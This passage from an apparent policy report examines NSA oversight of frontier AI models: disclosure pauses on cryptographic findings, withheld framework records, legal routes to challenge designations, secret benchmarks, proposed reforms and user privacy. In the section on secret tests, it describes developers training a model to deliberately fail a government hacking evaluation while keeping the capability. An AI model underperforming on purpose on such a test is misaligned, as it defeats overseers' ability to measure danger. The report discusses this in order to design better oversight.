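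The NSA has neither confirmed nor denied making the request. The companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when" but doesn't mention a pause. The nearest thing to on-the-record confirmation comes from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said on a podcast that "the government correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

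It therefore seems very likely that the NSA asked, though the newspapers' anonymous sources may overlap. It is less clear whether the companies could have refused. The NSA was considering further rules, such as security clearances for researchers, but Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Both halves of the NSA had a reason to make the request. Its defenders would want to keep a method of breaking codes away from China until people had replaced the codes, while its code-breakers would want to be the only ones who had it. The agency's public behaviour favours the defensive explanation, because an agency that cared only about reading foreign messages would be unlikely to warn the whole world to change its codes. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA called on 2 December for a faster move to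 codes designed to withstand quantum computers, citing what AI companies had told it privately.

The warning doesn't settle the matter. New codes don't protect messages that a spy agency recorded years ago and stored in the hope of reading them later. The reported plan to give the NSA a first look at important findings would also help the code-breakers, who could use a method before anyone else knew it existed. But the same plan would let the defenders prepare a warning, so an outsider who saw only the plan couldn't tell which purpose it served.

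The equities process offers little help here because it deals with flaws that the government finds in products. Companies found these weaknesses, which are in mathematics that nobody owns. No public document shows that the review board considered them. If the reports are right, the NSA has influenced when the public hears about other people's discoveries, without the votes from Commerce and Homeland Security that the charter would require for the NSA's own discoveries.

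Critics also doubt that a pause can work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. The companies' statement cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

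The timing partly supports the critics. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more than most about the danger, expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. A 90-day lead would run out before then, so secrecy alone isn't enough, and users need an early warning even if it gives adversaries a hint. Keeping the exact methods private for a while is easier to justify. Both companies have done so, and they are also making it harder for customers to use their models to attack common codes.

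### How far the defence of the dual mission carries over to AI

Supporters of the dual mission argue that people who attack systems are better at defending them. Both they and their critics can cite the NSA's work on a new American encryption standard in the 1970s. The agency helped to strengthen part of the standard against a method of attack that academics didn't publish until years later, but it also argued for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force.

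This argument applies well to the theft of model weights. A thief has to get past passwords, employees and networks, and the NSA has decades of experience doing this to others. The argument applies less well to attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. University researchers and the developers discovered much of what is publicly known about these attacks, and there is little public evidence that the NSA is far ahead of them.

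Supporters also say that the government usually discloses the flaws it finds. The NSA has disclosed some important ones. In January 2020, it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital signatures and allowed the company to name it as the source. But the 91% figure describes older software flaws handled under older rules. It doesn't cover model weaknesses that an agency might never submit, or the thousands of flaws that a model might find. A developer deciding whether to trust the NSA would learn more from a yearly count of AI flaws found, disclosed and kept secret, even without details.

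The last argument is that separate agencies share less information. This does happen, and speed matters when someone is stealing a model. An NSA hacker inside a foreign intelligence service's network might see an American company's model weights arrive there. Defenders in the same agency could hear of it the same day. A separate agency, like Germany's cyber security agency, might have to wait for a formal report.

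But the main obstacle in that case would remain after a merger. Warning the company could reveal to the foreign service that the NSA was inside its network, and the NSA's hackers would still want to protect their access. Someone would have to choose between giving the warning and protecting the access. Britain's GCHQ also both attacks and defends systems, but the head of its defensive arm chairs the senior committee in the procedure it published in 2018 for deciding whether to keep flaws secret or disclose them. The NSA could copy this for AI without splitting itself up, by giving its cybersecurity chief the final decision on whether to warn a developer. The hackers would lose some of their access to foreign networks, and developers would have more reason to expect a warning.

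## Secrecy, appeal and oversight

A rule in favour of warning developers would do little good unless somebody outside the NSA could check that the agency followed it. The Director's decisions about covered frontier models need outside checks too. A developer may think the Director has misjudged its model, a researcher may doubt the test, and a citizen may want to know which companies get powerful models early. American law gives them several ways to get information and raise objections, but most of these are less effective against a security agency than against a civilian institute or a regulator.

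### A say before the rule exists

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an American regulator to publish a draft of a rule that would bind companies, take comments from anyone and explain the final rule. A researcher could use the comment period to point out that a proposed test measures the wrong thing. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down.

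The Act makes an exception for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and could plausibly claim this exception, but it depends on the function, not the agency performing it. A secret test of whether a model could help foreign hackers sounds military, much more so than a rule about when an American company may sell software to American hospitals.

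The government has not had to argue the point, because section 3 of Executive Order 14409 binds no developer. The Act lets agencies issue statements of policy without taking comments, and it does not apply to the President. CAISI's voluntary guidelines don't need a comment period, though NIST usually publishes drafts of its guidance. The European Commission consulted on its rules for inspecting models, and a trade association used the consultation to complain about the security of model weights before the rules were final.

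### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. An agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and a judge can order it to hand over records it wrongly withheld, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked in August for the voluntary framework and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The NSA, which is not a defendant, would have been harder to sue for records because a 1959 law protects information about its organisation and activities even when that information is unclassified.

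More than two dozen organisations from both left and right had also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Open-source developers had a particular grievance because officials had largely left them out when previewing the framework to industry (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

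The government refused on 30 October to release records on its AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The fullest public account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and its index of the documents. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full.

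The framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, so officials have apparently classified at least some of a document they went over with companies' staff in August. The executive order required a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that only participating companies would get the details.

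Another 28 records are emails, and one Commerce letter, telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to get a covered model early. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The index doesn't name the models, but its entries fit Sam Altman's reported remark that officials would approve access customer by customer better than they fit OpenAI's milder public version.

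The government relied partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which keeps companies' threat reports out of public view, to withhold these emails and the framework. It reasoned that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The only record it identified on the legal authority for the framework is a draft of the executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged, so citizens cannot find out which law officials thought they were using.

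No court seems to have ruled on the refusal. A judge could read the documents in private and order the release of some passages, but judges usually defer to officials on what is secret. A request can also take longer than a developer needs to replace a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

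Civilian bodies are not necessarily more open. CAISI's records are covered by the US Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The difference between civilian and intelligence bodies is sharper in Britain, where anyone may request records from the department that runs the AI Security Institute, but GCHQ is entirely outside the UK Freedom of Information Act.

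### Going to court

Executive Order 14409, like nearly every executive order, creates no enforceable rights of its own. A developer that wanted to challenge its designation would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows lawsuits only against final decisions with legal consequences. A designation that requires nothing of the developer would probably not qualify.

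If Commerce responded to the label with export controls, the developer might be unable to challenge either decision through ordinary court review. The label alone could have too little effect to be challenged, and most export controls are exempt from such review even though they have legal consequences. The developer could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution.

That argument can succeed. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The administration was still fighting over the label in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress. But Anthropic knew about the label and could show the harm it caused. A company cannot sue if it does not know that the NSA has designated its model. If it does sue, the government may withhold its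 evidence as a state secret.

Researchers and citizens have a harder time in court, because American courts hear only people who have personally suffered a concrete injury. Being refused a record counts as an injury but thinking that the NSA's benchmark is badly designed does not, which explains why Protect Democracy's case is about documents and not the framework's legality.

A lawsuit over an unfavourable CAISI report would probably fail too, since the report imposes no duty. But a developer that disagrees with a published test can publish a rebuttal. If the model's weights are public, a university can also repeat the test and settle the dispute without anyone going to court.

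### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

The NSA and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files, question staff and publish an unclassified summary. An inspector general could find out whether the Director designated a model on good evidence or because somebody in the White House disliked its maker, but could not overturn the designation. The President can also dismiss inspectors general.

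The White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 have no inspector general, so no watchdog of that kind covers the better-documented half of the government's dealings with developers.

The House and Senate intelligence committees can also read secret material. By statute, the intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is debatable whether this includes judging an American company's product, since the NSA could describe that work as cyber security. The committees can ask about it either way, and the agencies will usually answer because the committees write their budgets into law.

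However, members are not allowed to tell the public what they learn, and a minority might not even get a debate. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, complained in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the 2027 intelligence bill that the chairman had refused to allow a vote on Wyden's two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. Wyden said he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment before. The chairman had ruled that Wyden filed the amendments late, and the committee upheld the ruling nine to eight.

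The table sets out the main routes.

| | NSA | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | May ask whether its model qualifies; no set appeal | Gets feedback under its agreement; may publish a rebuttal | Sees the findings against it, replies, and can go to court |
| **Researcher** | Cannot see the benchmark | Can repeat tests that CAISI publishes, if the weights are public | Can comment on draft rules |
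| **Citizen** | Can request records, with broad exemptions | Can request records, except trade secrets and other exempt material | Can request documents, except those that would harm an investigation or commercial interests |

### Secret tests and public thresholds

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Suppose it consists of 200 hacking exercises. If the NSA published them, a developer could train its model on the answers, and the score would measure memory more than skill. Developers might also cheat to get a low score, because a high one brings scrutiny. A company could train its model to fail those 200 exercises while leaving it just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network. The list would also show attackers which techniques the government thinks most dangerous, and perhaps how to carry them out.

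This justifies keeping the exercises secret, but not everything else about the process. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she distinguishes the methods of assessment from the threshold that triggers a review, using export control as her model. For decades the government published the key lengths and processor speeds at which its export rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed secret.

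The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a manufacturer can measure the speed of its own chip, whereas a developer can't check its model against a threshold such as "scores above 70 on a secret test". De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, possibly alongside a figure for the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ calculations, and an earlier American threshold was 10²⁶. A developer knows how much computing power it will use before training begins. But this is a poor measure of danger, as De Mooy acknowledges, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, and further training that uses little computing power can add abilities without exceeding the threshold.

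A threshold based on ability would be more relevant, and Britain's Zero Energy test suggests that a government could state one in public. If the threshold were "can take over a well-built company network, unaided, when nobody is defending it", developers would know roughly what to look for without the government revealing any exercise. They would still dispute borderline cases, but they would know what standard was being applied.

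The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic under the export control system, which De Mooy holds up as an example, but no published threshold had given the company reason to expect it. Public thresholds give companies less certainty when officials can also act by private letter.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The first is what makes a model subject to the framework, including how strong the evidence has to be. The second is how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. She wants a fixed limit, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. She also wants each review to end with written reasons and one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions.

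Her third question is who gets early access. She put the number of approved organisations at about 100 in August, with no published criteria for joining them. The fourth is what a developer can do about a mistaken decision. She wants developers to have a written explanation, a way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Finally, she asks what the public will learn. At a minimum, she wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what their results were, and to give prompt notice of any restriction. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures Congress would have to renew the scheme for it to continue.

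The yearly figures would be the easiest to provide, since a foreign spy would probably gain little from learning that the NSA had reviewed nine models in a year. Automatic release is her most contentious idea. It would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely by never finishing the tests, but it would also put pressure on testers who found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day. They would need a legal power to extend the restriction, and it is unclear whether they have one outside export control.

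### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the NSA Director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch his mistakes. The federation, a science policy group, wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are non-government laboratories that work for federal agencies under long contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and developers don't pay them. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

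These centres would be independent of the companies, but much less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Its mathematicians could certainly spot a badly designed test, but it would be hard for them to contradict their main customer. A centre with a different sponsor, or one that also reported to Congress, would be a better choice.

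The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does and written in consultation with the NSA and CISA. De Mooy wants published criteria too. They would reduce the danger of political favouritism, because a rejected power company could compare itself with those that were accepted.

The federation and De Mooy differ on who should check the NSA. The federation would leave the threshold classified and add experts inside the secret process, which would help catch technical errors. De Mooy would open more of the process to the developer and the public, which would help guard against unfair or politically motivated decisions. The two ideas are compatible. The Center for American Progress goes further than either. It wants Congress to pass a statute under which any restriction on a model would come with mandatory disclosure, access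 to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to override it.

### Intelligence agencies and domestic affairs

The NSA is more involved in domestic life when it judges American companies' products than when it intercepts foreign armies' communications. In views appended to the Senate committee's report, senators from both parties express concern about intelligence agencies becoming more involved in domestic life, though neither side was writing about AI designations.

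Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman, and four Republican colleagues accused agencies under President Biden of "mission creep into purely domestic activities". Their examples include reports on domestic terrorism with no foreign connection and the role of a Homeland Security intelligence office in a short-lived disinformation board. Their bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and bar the Homeland Security office from collecting information on Americans.

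Wyden sees the same drift under President Trump, writing that the National Counterterrorism Center was expanding into domestic law enforcement in a way that endangered Americans' rights. He also called the bill's new counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department "wrongheaded and unnecessary", and objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation for several intelligence posts, including the CIA's general counsel. Each side worries most about the other party's administration, but both agree that agencies go beyond their proper roles when nobody stops them.

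The Republicans' remedy, a narrower definition of "intelligence", might not affect the NSA's work on AI, because testing whether an American model can hack is arguably not intelligence. An effective limit would have to address the testing directly, for example by forbidding the NSA to assess a model's political opinions.

In October the President gave an intelligence official a public domestic role by choosing Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has a 120-day timetable and has told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Senate bill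 would declare that the Director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, so he could ask for these reports but not subpoena them.

### Could access to a model expose its users?

The NSA generally needs a court order to target an American's communications. Under Executive Order 12333, it may keep and share information about Americans, including American companies, only under procedures the Attorney General has approved. These rules allow an agency to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. A developer can consent to the NSA studying its model, but it is much less clear that the developer can consent on behalf of the model's users.

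Ordinary testing should reveal little about a developer's customers, because testers write their own questions and a copy of the model's weights does not include the developer's records of customers' conversations. If the developer trained the model on those conversations, however, the model might repeat parts of them. The developer could reduce this risk by removing personal details before training.

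The larger danger comes from the help given alongside the tests. If the NSA investigates a distillation campaign, it may want to see what the users of suspicious accounts asked, and some of those users will be innocent. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity, which presumably means telling officials about particular users. Companies have already sent customer lists to the National Cyber Director's office, though the customers listed seem to be organisations.

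Relying on companies' goodwill has a bad precedent. From 1945 until 1975, American telegraph companies voluntarily gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including many sent by Americans, without the senders' knowledge. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, exposed the programme, called SHAMROCK, in 1975, and Congress later passed the law that requires court orders.

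Executive Order 14409 promises safeguards for models that developers hand over, but these protect the developer's secrets and do not mention users' privacy. The unpublished framework may cover it. A short public rule would be better. It would bar testers from receiving users' conversations without a warrant or the users' consent, except for the minimum needed to investigate an attack.

Officials also have to guard whatever they collect. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers. A hacker who broke into one government network might learn about several developers' models.

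### Bills before Congress

The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would do more to inform the committees than the public. The Director of National Intelligence would have to send the committees an assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of advanced AI technology, including model weights. The requirement would not cover decisions to block exports, so the committees would not have learned of the June letter to Anthropic through it. Whistleblowers planning to approach the committees would get advice within seven days on how to avoid revealing secrets to the wrong people. But the committee's summary of the bill lists no appeal for a developer whose model the NSA has designated. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3, but it is not yet law.

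Other bills deal with AI developers more directly. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of the most capable models, but in July it was still a discussion draft. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain models before release.

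In August, the Center for American Progress wrote that two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, had recently been introduced, and described them as early attempts to settle when the government may restrict a model. None of these bills appears to have become law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.
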